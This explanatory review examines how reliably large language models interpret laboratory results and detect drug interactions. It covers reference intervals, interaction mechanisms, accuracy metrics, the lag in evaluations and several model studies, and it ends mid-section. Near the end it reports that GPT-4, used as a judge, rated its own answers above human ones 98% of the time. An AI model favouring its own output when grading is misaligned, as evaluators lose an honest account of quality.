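# How reliably large language models interpret laboratory results and detect drug interactions

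## What the two tasks require and how performance is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions in prose. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Clinicians and patients now ask LLMs what a blood test means and whether two medicines are safe together. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* (Niu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 46% of patients searched the web to understand their test results. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes nearly 3% of hospital admissions to drug interactions.

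Interpreting a laboratory result means judging what it means for a particular person, and the report may lack much of the information needed to do so. Detecting a drug interaction seems a more factual task, although the databases that pharmacists consult do not always agree. How often a model succeeds at either task depends on the model, what researchers ask it to do, and which answers they count as correct.

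### Reading a laboratory report

Each line of a laboratory report gives a value, a unit and a reference interval for one analyte, the substance or property that the test measures, such as potassium or haemoglobin. Units differ between countries, so a haemoglobin of 12.0 g/dL on an American report would appear as 120 g/L on a Canadian one. Comparing the American number with the Canadian range would produce a tenfold error.

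The reference interval is the range that covers the central 95% of results in a defined healthy population, for a given laboratory method. A result means very little without it. In *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, Timbrell (2024) gives the example of a result of 51 in arbitrary units, which would be very high for C-reactive protein, a marker that rises with inflammation, but would usually call for no further tests if it were for ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores. Laboratories used to call the interval the "normal range", and many people still do, but Timbrell objects to the phrase because patients can take "not normal" to mean "ill".

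To set a reference interval, a laboratory tests at least 120 healthy people and excludes the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of results. With 120 people, that removes three at each end, so each limit depends on only a few people's results. Ideally, every laboratory would do this for each age group, sex and ethnic group it serves. Doles, Mon and colleagues (2025) call that "essentially impractical" in *Interpretating Normal Values and Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests*, and laboratories instead borrow ranges from textbooks, historic standards or equipment manufacturers.

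The right interval therefore depends on who the patient is and which machine measured the sample. Doles and colleagues put the lower limit for haemoglobin at 12.0 g/dL in adult women and 14.0 g/dL in adult men, while a newborn girl with 12.0 g/dL has anaemia. Blood gas analysers in emergency departments give haemoglobin values 0.5 to 1.0 g/dL higher than the same hospital's main laboratory. Results for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, still differed more than fourfold between methods in 2024. Only three analytes (cholesterol, creatinine and haemoglobin A1c) have gone through international harmonisation, which makes different methods give the same result. For this reason, the Croatian national recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* require every result to be reported with an interval or decision limit for the patient's age and sex. A range that a model reproduces from its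 training text may be one that applies to a different laboratory.

An abnormal result does not mean that the patient is ill, because the reference interval is set so that 5% of healthy people fall outside it on any single test. If a panel contains n independent tests, the chance that a healthy person has at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20. Timbrell points out that tests in a real panel are not fully independent. Two liver enzymes tend to rise together, for example, so somewhat fewer healthy people will have an abnormal result than the formula predicts. Even so, one mildly abnormal value on a long panel is weak evidence of disease.

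Reference intervals also depend on which healthy people are used to set them. Many of the intervals in use come from blood donors, who are often younger than hospital patients. Doles and colleagues give the example of serum free light chains, proteins that doctors measure when they suspect certain blood disorders. With ranges from blood donors, 36% of adults at a tertiary hospital had an abnormal value but no evidence of such a disorder.

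A decision limit is the value at which a doctor diagnoses a disease or changes treatment. A reference interval comes only from healthy people, so it cannot show where disease begins. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* explains that a decision limit needs data from patients. The two can conflict, as they do for haemoglobin in young children. The World Health Organization defines anaemia in children aged 6 to 59 months as a haemoglobin below 110 g/L. In a sample of young Canadian children, *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume* reports a lower reference limit below that cut-off, so a toddler can have a result within the interval and still have anaemia by the WHO definition.

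A critical value, also called a panic value, is a result so extreme that the laboratory must alert the clinician directly. Most abnormal results are far less extreme. Doles and colleagues propose that reports for patients include a short comment on urgency. A slightly unusual sodium result would get "No immediate concern", while a haemoglobin below 7.0 g/dL would get advice to contact a doctor soon. The laboratory would still alert the clinician directly about critical values.

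Whether a result is above or below the normal range can matter as much as how far outside it falls. High creatinine points to poor kidney function, but low creatinine usually reflects little muscle rather than unusually good kidneys. Results can also be wrong. Timbrell lists several causes of a falsely high potassium, including burst red cells, a clenched fist during the blood draw and the wrong temperature in transport. Laboratories guard against such errors partly with a "delta check", which holds back a result that differs too much from the patient's previous one. A chatbot often sees only a single report, so it has no previous result to compare.

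A test of "laboratory interpretation" may require a model to recall a reference range, label a value high or low, judge how urgent it is, or explain its likely cause. These are different skills, and a score on one is weak evidence of ability in the others.

### How two drugs interact

In a drug-drug interaction (DDI), one drug changes the effect or blood level of another. The two main mechanisms are pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic. A pharmacokinetic interaction changes how much of a drug is in the body, for example by slowing its breakdown. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, both drugs act on the same bodily function, so their effects add up or work against each other, even if their levels stay the same.

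Clarithromycin and simvastatin have a pharmacokinetic interaction. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin, so simvastatin accumulates. According to studies cited in *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*, total exposure to simvastatin rises about tenfold and its peak level seven- to eightfold. Too much simvastatin damages muscle. In the severe form, rhabdomyolysis, muscle breaks down and releases protein that can injure the kidneys, which is occasionally fatal.

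The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a label for each medicine with instructions for prescribers. The 2023 label for simvastatin, the FDA's *ZOCOR® (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, rules out combining it with clarithromycin. If a patient needs a drug like clarithromycin, the prescriber should stop simvastatin during that treatment. The label also reports that the risk of muscle disease rises with the dose of simvastatin. In trials, about 0.03% of patients taking 20 mg a day developed muscle disease, compared with 0.61% of those taking 80 mg.

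The familiar example of a pharmacodynamic interaction is warfarin with aspirin. Warfarin reduces the body's supply of working clotting factors, and aspirin keeps platelets from clumping together, so a patient on both bleeds more easily even if neither drug changes the blood level of the other. Simvastatin can interact in this way with daptomycin, another antibiotic. Daptomycin can harm muscle on its own, and the FDA label advises prescribers to consider pausing simvastatin while a patient takes daptomycin.

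A prescriber usually needs to know more than whether two drugs interact. Verapamil, a blood pressure drug, also interacts with simvastatin, but the label only caps simvastatin at 10 mg a day, or 20 mg with amlodipine. Patients on warfarin or related anticoagulants can take simvastatin as long as someone monitors their INR, a laboratory measure of how slowly the blood clots. In one group of patients with high blood lipids, adding simvastatin raised the INR from 2.6 to 3.4. Managing that pair safely therefore requires both recognising the interaction and interpreting a blood test. A study that scores only whether a model labels a pair "interacting" doesn't test whether the model can identify the mechanism, the seriousness or what to do about it.

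### Interaction checkers and language models

Pharmacists usually look up a pair of drugs in an interaction checker, software that searches a database written by experts. Widely used checkers include Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp), Micromedex and Drugs.com. The user enters two drug names, and the program displays the entry for that pair, generally with a severity rating. Lexidrug grades interactions by letter, where B means no action is needed, C means monitor therapy, D means consider changing therapy and X means avoid the combination. The same pair always returns the same entry until an editor revises it.

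Checkers also have weaknesses. A checker's database contains only what its editors have entered, so an empty result can mean either that the pair is harmless or that nobody has assessed it. Checkers also differ in how they rate the same pair. They produce many minor warnings, and clinicians learn to ignore them, a tendency known as alert fatigue.

An LLM used by itself generates answers from patterns learned from text, without consulting a table of drug pairs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Given a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, appends it and repeats. Its output about clarithromycin therefore comes from patterns in text that discussed clarithromycin. One advantage is that a user can describe the patient's age, kidney function and symptoms in ordinary language, and the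 answer can take them into account. But the model can produce an equally fluent answer where the training text was thin, outdated or contradictory. A fluent statement that is made up or false is called a hallucination.

The picking step usually involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same question can get different answers at different times. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) notes that answers also vary with the wording of the question and the version of the model, and recommends that laboratories fix and document all of these. Niu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gave consistent answers to the same questions 85% to 88% of the time over four days. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

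Companies also update models without changing their names. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, researchers gave GPT-4 the same British medical exam questions in June 2023 and December 2024. With multiple-choice options, its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. A published score for "GPT-4" therefore reflects how the model performed on a particular date. If researchers asked each question only once, the score also reflects only one of the possible answers the model could have given to each question.

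### Counting right and wrong answers

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the source whose answer a study counts as correct. In the 30 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed, researchers checked models that support clinical decisions against databases such as Lexicomp or against expert opinion. If the standard is wrong about whether two drugs interact, the study counts a model's correct answer as an error.

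For a yes-or-no question, each answer then falls into one of four cells:

| | Standard: interaction | Standard: no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the pair** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Model does not flag it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true interactions that the model detects.
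- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of harmless pairs that it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its alarms that are correct.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of its all-clears that are correct.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all answers.

The same table works for laboratory results, with "abnormal" in place of "interaction". Computer science papers often call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and combine them in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

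Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give. Its formula is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Ong and colleagues report a study in which the risk ratings of Bard, an early Google chatbot, had a kappa of 0.01 with those of the Lexicomp database, which is close to chance level.

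Sensitivity and specificity describe how a model handles interacting and non-interacting pairs, respectively. PPV also depends on how common interactions are among the pairs tested. For example, a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be tested on two sets of 1,000 pairs. Half the pairs interact in the first set and 5% in the second, which is closer to a setting where most combinations are harmless.

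| | 500 of 1,000 pairs interact | 50 of 1,000 pairs interact |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 45 |
| False negatives | 50 | 5 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| True negatives | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 90% | 32% |
| NPV | 90% | 99.4% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The model is identical in both columns. Nine in ten of its alarms are correct in the first column, but only 45 of 140 (about one in three) are correct in the second, because there are so many harmless pairs to flag by mistake. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5% to bring PPV back to 90% at the lower prevalence, with sensitivity unchanged.

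Researchers often build test sets with a large share of known interactions, because a random sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity well. The PPV from such a set will be too high for a setting where interactions are rare. Accuracy is misleading when interactions are rare. On the second set, a program that never flagged anything would score 95%, better than the model in the table, despite missing all 50 interactions and having a kappa of 0. Kappa also changes with prevalence, as the last row shows, so two studies with different mixes of pairs can report different kappas for equally good models.

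Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe work by Graham and colleagues on non-LLM software designed to detect blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. Such mix-ups are rare. In a simulation at low prevalence, the PPV for one type of blood count ranged from 0.01 (99 false alarms in every 100) to 0.67, depending on the alarm threshold the researchers set.

Much of what an LLM writes cannot be scored as a true or false positive or negative. An explanation of a blood test can identify the abnormal value and give sound advice but miss the likely cause. Researchers ask experts to grade such answers for quality or completeness on a scale, and the result depends on who the experts are and what they look for. An average quality score of 4 out of 5 cannot be converted into an error rate, and it may hide one dangerous answer among many good ones.

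### The delay between models tested and models in use

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, dates from 2022 but still features in much of the medical research on large language models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 papers and found 2,070 that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, published a median of two years after the model's release. Among all papers that named a model, the average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. The most rigorous designs were among the furthest behind. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version.

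*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared LLMs in medicine and other fields. Among those published in 2026, the newest model tested had a median age of 531 days, and 97% of the papers whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor. Of the journal articles overtaken in this way, four in five were already out of date when the journal received the manuscript, so slow journals explain only part of the lag.

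Even a study published quickly is soon out of date. *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, a February 2026 paper on diabetes in pregnancy, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025, a short delay for the field. All three models date from 2025, GPT-5 from August. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) note in *Frontier Lag* that by May 2026 researchers had GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have come into use since.

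Papers often omit the settings and date of a test. Many recent models can work through intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often switch this mode on or off. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, 21% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether the mode was on, and 18% of all the full-text papers stated when the researchers ran the test.

A result for an older model applies to that model under the conditions tested. It can show which kinds of error to look for in a newer model, but neither that result nor a later release date establishes the newer model's error rate. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models scored higher on average, but models from the same period differed so much that the paper advised hospitals not to treat recency as a sign of clinical performance.

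## Whether a model knows the normal range for a test

The first step in interpreting a laboratory result is to decide whether the number is low, normal or high. When the report prints a reference interval beside the result, a model only has to compare the numbers. When the interval is missing, the model has to recall one from its training, and if it recalls the wrong one, it can compare the numbers correctly and still give the wrong answer. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, point out that people who ask about their results online often leave the interval out.

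### When the report gives the range

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether models could tell if a laboratory result was below, within or above its reference range when given that range. The results came from the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain. The researchers expected anyone who can read numbers to get every answer right. They tested three versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

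| Model | Low results labelled correctly | High results labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Picking one of the three labels at random would give the right answer a third of the time, so two of these six scores are worse than guessing. The researchers had also switched off randomness in the models' output, so repeating a question would have produced the same mistake.

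In a separate test, the models generally diagnosed patients better when the researchers first removed all the normal results. One explanation is that the models could not identify which results were abnormal. Another is that they had less to read. The same models also tended to diagnose better from a single type of examination than from all of them together, which fits the second explanation.

We can infer little from these figures about stronger models, including some that already existed. The terms of the hospital database forbid sending its data to outside companies, so Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4. They cite scores of 58.4% for Llama 2, 53.6% for GPT-3.5 and 90.2% for GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, still cites the Boston study, alongside better results from newer models. But those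 results are for listing possible diagnoses, which is a different skill from comparing a test result with its normal range.

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, came closer to testing that skill in newer models, although they used vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure instead of laboratory results. They gave 17 models a series of up to 50 sets of readings per patient. Half of the comparison questions asked when a measurement first went above or below a stated threshold, and the other half asked when it was highest or lowest. Each patient's data came in several formats, including structured records and text that imitated doctors' notes.

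| Model | Comparison questions correct, structured records | Comparison questions correct, note-style text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 94.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.5% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 25.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The best scores are far above those of the Llama 2 models, even though the task is harder. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact date and time, so a model could recognise that a heart rate was too high and still be marked wrong for choosing the wrong reading. GPT-5's 86.7% therefore doesn't measure how often it would label a single potassium result correctly, and its error rate on that task could be much lower.

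Nearly all the models did worst at identifying when a measurement first fell below a threshold. Two of the three Llama 2 models had also done worse on low results than on high ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models confuse the direction of the comparison or select the wrong record.

Training a model further on medical text did not reliably help. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 1.6%, compared with 63.5% for Gemma 3 itself. MedGemma's score may be so low partly because its answers were in the wrong format. Two other medical models, whose training included worked reasoning, did better than the general model they were built from when the data was in structured records.

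The note-style text lowered GPT-5's score by 14 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from errors in the benchmark, since a manual check found them in 4 of 100 rewritten samples. To find out what else made the notes difficult, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a related task that involved counting abnormal readings. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the extra errors, while changing the punctuation or order had almost no effect. It may therefore help to include the unit and the full name of the test when typing a laboratory result into a chatbot.

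A model can also correctly identify a result as high or low but exaggerate how far it is outside the normal range. Physicians who reviewed *LLMonFHIR*, a 2025 app that answers patients' questions about their own health records, found its judgements about ranges mostly accurate, but it sometimes described values only just outside the range as excessively high. Identifying the abnormal items in a blood count requires comparing every value in the report with its normal range.

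### When the model has to recall the range

Meyer and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne tested how consistently models recall reference intervals. In each prompt, they described a 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg, named a laboratory test, and asked only for the lower limit, upper limit and unit. They sent the prompt 100 times per session for each sex and each of about 120 tests. They ran two sessions a day for five days with each of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), for a total of 726,000 requests. The data are from 2024, although the paper appeared in December 2025.

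After exclusions, the researchers analysed 246,842 intervals for 47 analytes. For each analyte they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the answers (how widely they spread around the mean) as a percentage of the mean. If a model gave the same limit every time, the CV would be zero.

The median coefficient of variation (CV) was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper limit, but CVs varied widely between analytes. The middle half ranged from 7% to 129% for the lower limit and from 4.5% to 45% for the upper limit. The patient's sex made no significant difference.

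Lower limits may look less stable partly because the CV divides the spread of the answers by their mean, and many lower limits are close to zero. Answers that alternate between 0.5 and 1.5 have a CV of 50%, while answers that alternate between 39.5 and 40.5 have a CV of 1.25%, although the gap is the same. For some tests with lower limits near zero, such as tumour markers, doctors only worry about high results, so an unstable lower limit would do little harm.

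The newer models were more consistent. At the upper limit, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median CV was more than twice GPT-4's and nearly four times GPT-4o's. The 15.8% figure combines all three models, so GPT-4o's is probably lower.

The effect on a patient depends on how close their result is to the limit. Suppose a model's answers for the upper limit of a liver enzyme average 40 units per litre, with a CV of 15.8%. The standard deviation is then 40 × 0.158, or about 6.3, so the model could easily answer 36 in one run and 45 in another. A patient's result of 42 would be "high" in the first run and "normal" in the second.

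If the answers follow a bell curve, the model would give a limit below 42 in about 62% of runs. Two runs would then contradict each other almost half the time. The table shows the same calculation for the upper limit's median CV and for its 25th and 75th percentiles.

| CV of the upper limit | Standard deviation | Runs in which 42 is "high" | Runs in which 60 is "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.8 | 87% | Nearly 100% |
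| 15.8% | 6.3 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 45.3% | 18.1 | 54% | 87% |

Real answers probably cluster on round numbers such as 35 and 40, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show that inconsistency mostly affects borderline results. At the median CV, a result of 60 would get the same label in almost every run.

A model that always gave 30 when the laboratory's limit was 40 would have had a perfect CV of zero, despite being wrong every time. *LabQAR*, a dataset from 2025, is designed to test accuracy. It contains 550 reference ranges for 363 tests, taken from authoritative medical sources, and notes how the ranges vary with age, sex, pregnancy and sample type. GPT-4o was the best of the models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, at both predicting ranges and labelling results. However, *LabQAR* checks answers against published ranges, which may differ from those of the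 laboratory that tested the patient's blood.

### Errors in units and calculations

Meyer and colleagues excluded almost two-thirds of the answers they collected, mostly because of inconsistent units. They dropped any test for which fewer than 80% of the answers used the same unit, which removed 75 tests and 410,645 requests, or 57% of the total.

Some of the inconsistencies were trivial, such as "liter" in one answer and "litre" in another. The models also wrote "pictogram" for picogram, and in some answers about haemoglobin they added Chinese characters to the percent sign. A few errors could badly mislead a patient. One answer gave the range for haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45 percent. Those numbers are correct as fractions, but the range in percent is 36 to 45. A patient with a healthy haematocrit of 41% would appear to have about 90 times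 the upper limit.

The researchers had good reason to exclude these tests, because pooling haemoglobin ranges in grams per litre with ranges in grams per decilitre would have produced a very large CV even if every answer was correct. But they acknowledge that the models may also be least reliable on the tests with the most confused units. The published CVs may therefore understate how much the answers vary across all the tests. It is hard to say by how much, because the rule also removed tests on which the models may have differed only in spelling.

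Another 8% of the answers did not follow the requested format, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced three-quarters of these. Some were sensible refusals. When asked about angiotensin-converting enzyme, for example, a model replied that the limits depend on the method and the laboratory, and advised the user to check the range given by the laboratory that did the test. The study counted this as a formatting failure, although it is probably the best possible answer for a patient.

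The most dangerous error the paper describes involved cyclosporin A, a drug that stops the immune system from rejecting a transplanted organ. Doctors measure its level in the blood to keep it within a target range. The model began with a range of 50 to 200 ng/mL, then multiplied both limits by the patient's weight of 70 kg and gave a final answer of 3,500 to 14,000 ng/mL. This was wrong because a concentration is already an amount per millilitre of blood, so it doesn't need to be adjusted for weight as doses often are. A patient with 1,000 ng/mL, five times the original upper limit, would seem to have far too little of the drug, and a doctor who trusted the model's range might increase the dose.

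The prompt had mentioned the patient's weight, which may have led to the calculation. An answer about ferritin had a different problem. It gave two ranges, 22 to 600 and 100 to 300 ng/mL, so a result of 400 would be normal by the first and high by the second.

To prepare data for *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 for the units and reference ranges of all the measurements in two hospital datasets. It supplied them for more than 80% of the measurements, but some of its units differed from those in the data, and the researchers adjusted the ranges using medical literature. Where the literature had no range, they used the middle half of the values in the dataset, which is a poor substitute for a reference interval because it automatically labels about half of the values as abnormal.

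### Why the recalled ranges vary

For many tests, a model has no single correct range to learn, because its training text contains different ranges from many laboratories, in several languages and systems of units. *Polaris* (2024), which describes an AI system that talks to patients by phone, attributes general models' confusion to these conflicting ranges on the internet. Because a model picks its words partly by chance, it can give one laboratory's range in one answer and another's in the next.

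The results from Cologne fit this explanation. Meyer and colleagues sorted the analytes by how far laboratories have agreed on a common way to measure them. The least standardised analytes had CVs three times as high as the best standardised at the lower limit, and more than twice as high at the upper limit. The models gave consistent ranges for pH, which laboratories measure in much the same way everywhere, but very inconsistent ranges for tumour markers such as free PSA and CA 19-9. The researchers suggest that models have also seen less high-quality text about poorly standardised tests. Their study can't separate that effect from the disagreement between laboratories.

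Differences between laboratories can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo when asked about the same tests. This improvement may be less useful than it appears, because a model could become more consistent by always giving the most common range in its training text. A patient whose laboratory uses another method would then get the same unsuitable range every time. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad count inaccurate reference information as a form of hallucination, but this mistake is hard to notice because the range may be correct for another laboratory.

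Meyer and colleagues recommend that public chatbots check whether a question includes a reference interval and ask for it if it is missing. They would also discourage patients from using chatbots to interpret their own results. The first proposal is easier to put into practice, because most patients with a laboratory report already have the interval in front of them. It would not prevent every error, since the patient could still copy the wrong unit. *Polaris* describes a safeguard that could help with this. It sets a wider "plausible range" for each test, and a value outside that range may mean the patient misreported the number.

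### Google's summaries of liver test ranges

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, are summaries written by a language model. In January 2026, a *Guardian* investigation found that they gave misleading answers to some health questions, including questions about the normal range for liver tests. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the summaries listed ranges without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity.

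The *Guardian* reported on January 11 that Google had removed the summaries for two searches asking for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary two days later. But slightly different wordings could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). Google said it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

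Neither search specifies a patient or a laboratory, so no single list of numbers could suit everyone who typed those words. "Liver blood tests" refers to a panel of several enzymes and proteins, each with its own range. A summary also appears without the questions a chatbot could ask first. The most serious risk is false reassurance, because someone with liver disease may have results inside the listed range and decide not to see a doctor.

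Blocking particular phrases does little to reduce this risk because people can ask the same question in many ways. In November 2026, Liver UK, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others signed an open letter to the UK's minister for AI that calls for general safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitoring of its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

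## Interpreting a whole report, with and without clinical context

Interpreting a whole laboratory report takes four steps, which many studies combine into a single score. The first is to identify the abnormal results, such as low haemoglobin and a low MCV (the average size of the red blood cells). The second is to recognise the pattern they form together, which in this case is microcytic anaemia. The third is to propose a diagnosis. Iron deficiency is the most common cause of this pattern, but thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, can also produce it. The fourth is to advise what to do, such as measuring ferritin to check for iron deficiency.

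A model needs only the report and its reference intervals to list the abnormal results, but diagnosis and advice often depend on clinical context (the patient's symptoms, history, medicines and examination findings). Some researchers gave the models plenty of context and others almost none, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

### The first tests of ChatGPT

*Potentials and pitfalls of ChatGPT and natural-language artificial intelligence models* (2023) reports a test of GPT-4 done within weeks of its release in March 2023. Cadamuro, Cabitza and colleagues, members of a working group of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, invented ten patients and wrote a report for each, with units, reference intervals, age and sex. They asked the model to act as a laboratory expert and explain the results to the patient, both one by one and together. They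 left out symptoms, medicines and medical history to imitate someone reading routine check-up results before talking to a doctor.

Seven laboratory specialists from the group rated the answers from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

| Quality | Median rating | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Correctness | 5 | 3 to 6 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Safety | 6 | 5 to 6 |

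GPT-4 recognised every test and could tell which values were outside their reference intervals, but it was much weaker at relating the results to one another. It discussed two liver enzymes, ALT and AST, together, but treated bilirubin and a third enzyme, GGT, separately. It also took a raised GGT as a sign of liver injury even when nothing else suggested it.

Its diagnoses were uneven. It correctly suspected diabetes in a man whose glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) were both high. For a woman with thalassaemia trait, it identified microcytic anaemia but didn't suggest a cause. It missed Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition that raises bilirubin, in both patients who probably had it.

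GPT-4's most worrying errors were in its advice. It gave one patient's severe anaemia (haemoglobin 77 g/L, lower limit 128) no more weight than their abnormal blood fats, and suggested that seeing a doctor would be a "good idea". It also failed to treat another patient's critically low glucose as an emergency. It sensibly advised a woman with leukaemia to see a doctor, but did not mention the blood smear that could have revealed the disease.

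The median safety rating was nevertheless the highest possible. GPT-4 recommended seeing a doctor in almost every case and never proposed a treatment, so most of its answers could do little harm. But the same advice is inadequate for a patient with a critical value, who needs to know that the result is urgent. The median does not reflect this because only two of the ten patients had critical values.

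Some of the specialists' criticism was harsh. They faulted the model for not considering that the patient with low glucose might be on the wrong dose of medication, and for not suspecting that some patients had eaten before their samples were taken. The prompt mentioned neither possibility, and the same group had written the cases and judged the answers. A good human specialist might still have asked about both. But the report did include the low glucose result, so the model should have recognized that it was urgent.

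At about the same time, Munoz-Zuluaga and colleagues in New York asked ChatGPT 65 questions about laboratory medicine from textbooks, board exams, consultations and real cases. Three faculty members graded the answers. The senior author, He Sarina Yang, gives the results for two versions of ChatGPT in the Clinical Chemistry podcast *Assessing the Accuracy and Clinical Utility of ChatGPT in Laboratory Medicine* (2023).

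| Grade | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 26% | 51% |
| Incomplete or partly correct | 31% | 23% |
| Wrong or misleading | 34% | 17% |
| Irrelevant | 9% | 9% |

Niu and colleagues quote the more precise figure of 50.7% for "ChatGPT", but this is GPT-4's score, and GPT-3.5 scored about half that. The 65 questions also covered laboratory management and US regulations, and only 30 asked for an interpretation, so the score does not measure interpretation alone. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 46.7% of those 30 correctly and 23.3% partly correctly, while the other 30% of its answers were wrong or irrelevant. With so few questions, one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

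Yang's examples suggest that the models had trouble mostly with diagnosis. When given a panel of liver enzymes, ChatGPT could not distinguish alcoholic hepatitis from other kinds of hepatitis, and wrote a long answer that did not fit the case. GPT-3.5 could not tell from blood results whether a patient's excess acid came from the lungs or from metabolism.

*Response accuracy of ChatGPT 3.5 Copilot and Gemini* (Kaftan, Hussain and Naser, 2024) compared three chatbots on ten simulated patients, each with results for eight tests of kidney function, blood sugar and blood fats. The researchers asked each chatbot for an interpretation, further examinations and a list of possible diagnoses. Three medical professionals gave each answer one accuracy score from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeated the test with only the two kidney results, urea and creatinine.

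| Chatbot | Median score, all eight tests | Median score, kidney tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini | 3 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 4 |

Gemini and ChatGPT-3.5 did better with two results than with eight. This could be because they struggled to relate results to each other, or because a shorter report leaves less room for mistakes of any kind. The scale makes the scores harder to interpret, because a 1 meant a wrong answer and a 2 meant the chatbot had not analysed the data. ChatGPT-3.5's median of 2 may therefore reflect vague answers more than false ones.

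Copilot's lead may have little to do with its language model, because it was built into a search engine and could draw on medical websites. Its answers were also longer, at 890 words, compared with fewer than 300 for each of the others. Kaftan and colleagues concluded that Copilot was the more accurate, but they tested only ten invented patients, which is too few to establish that it would be more accurate for real patients.

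### Questions that patients asked

A patient's question may include symptoms or a medical history, but it may also leave out important information. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three open models (Llama 2, MedAlpaca and ORCA_mini) answered 53 questions about test results from Yahoo! Answers, a website where members of the public answered each other's questions. GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with the highest-rated human one. It rated its own answers more correct than the human ones 98% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 100% of the time.

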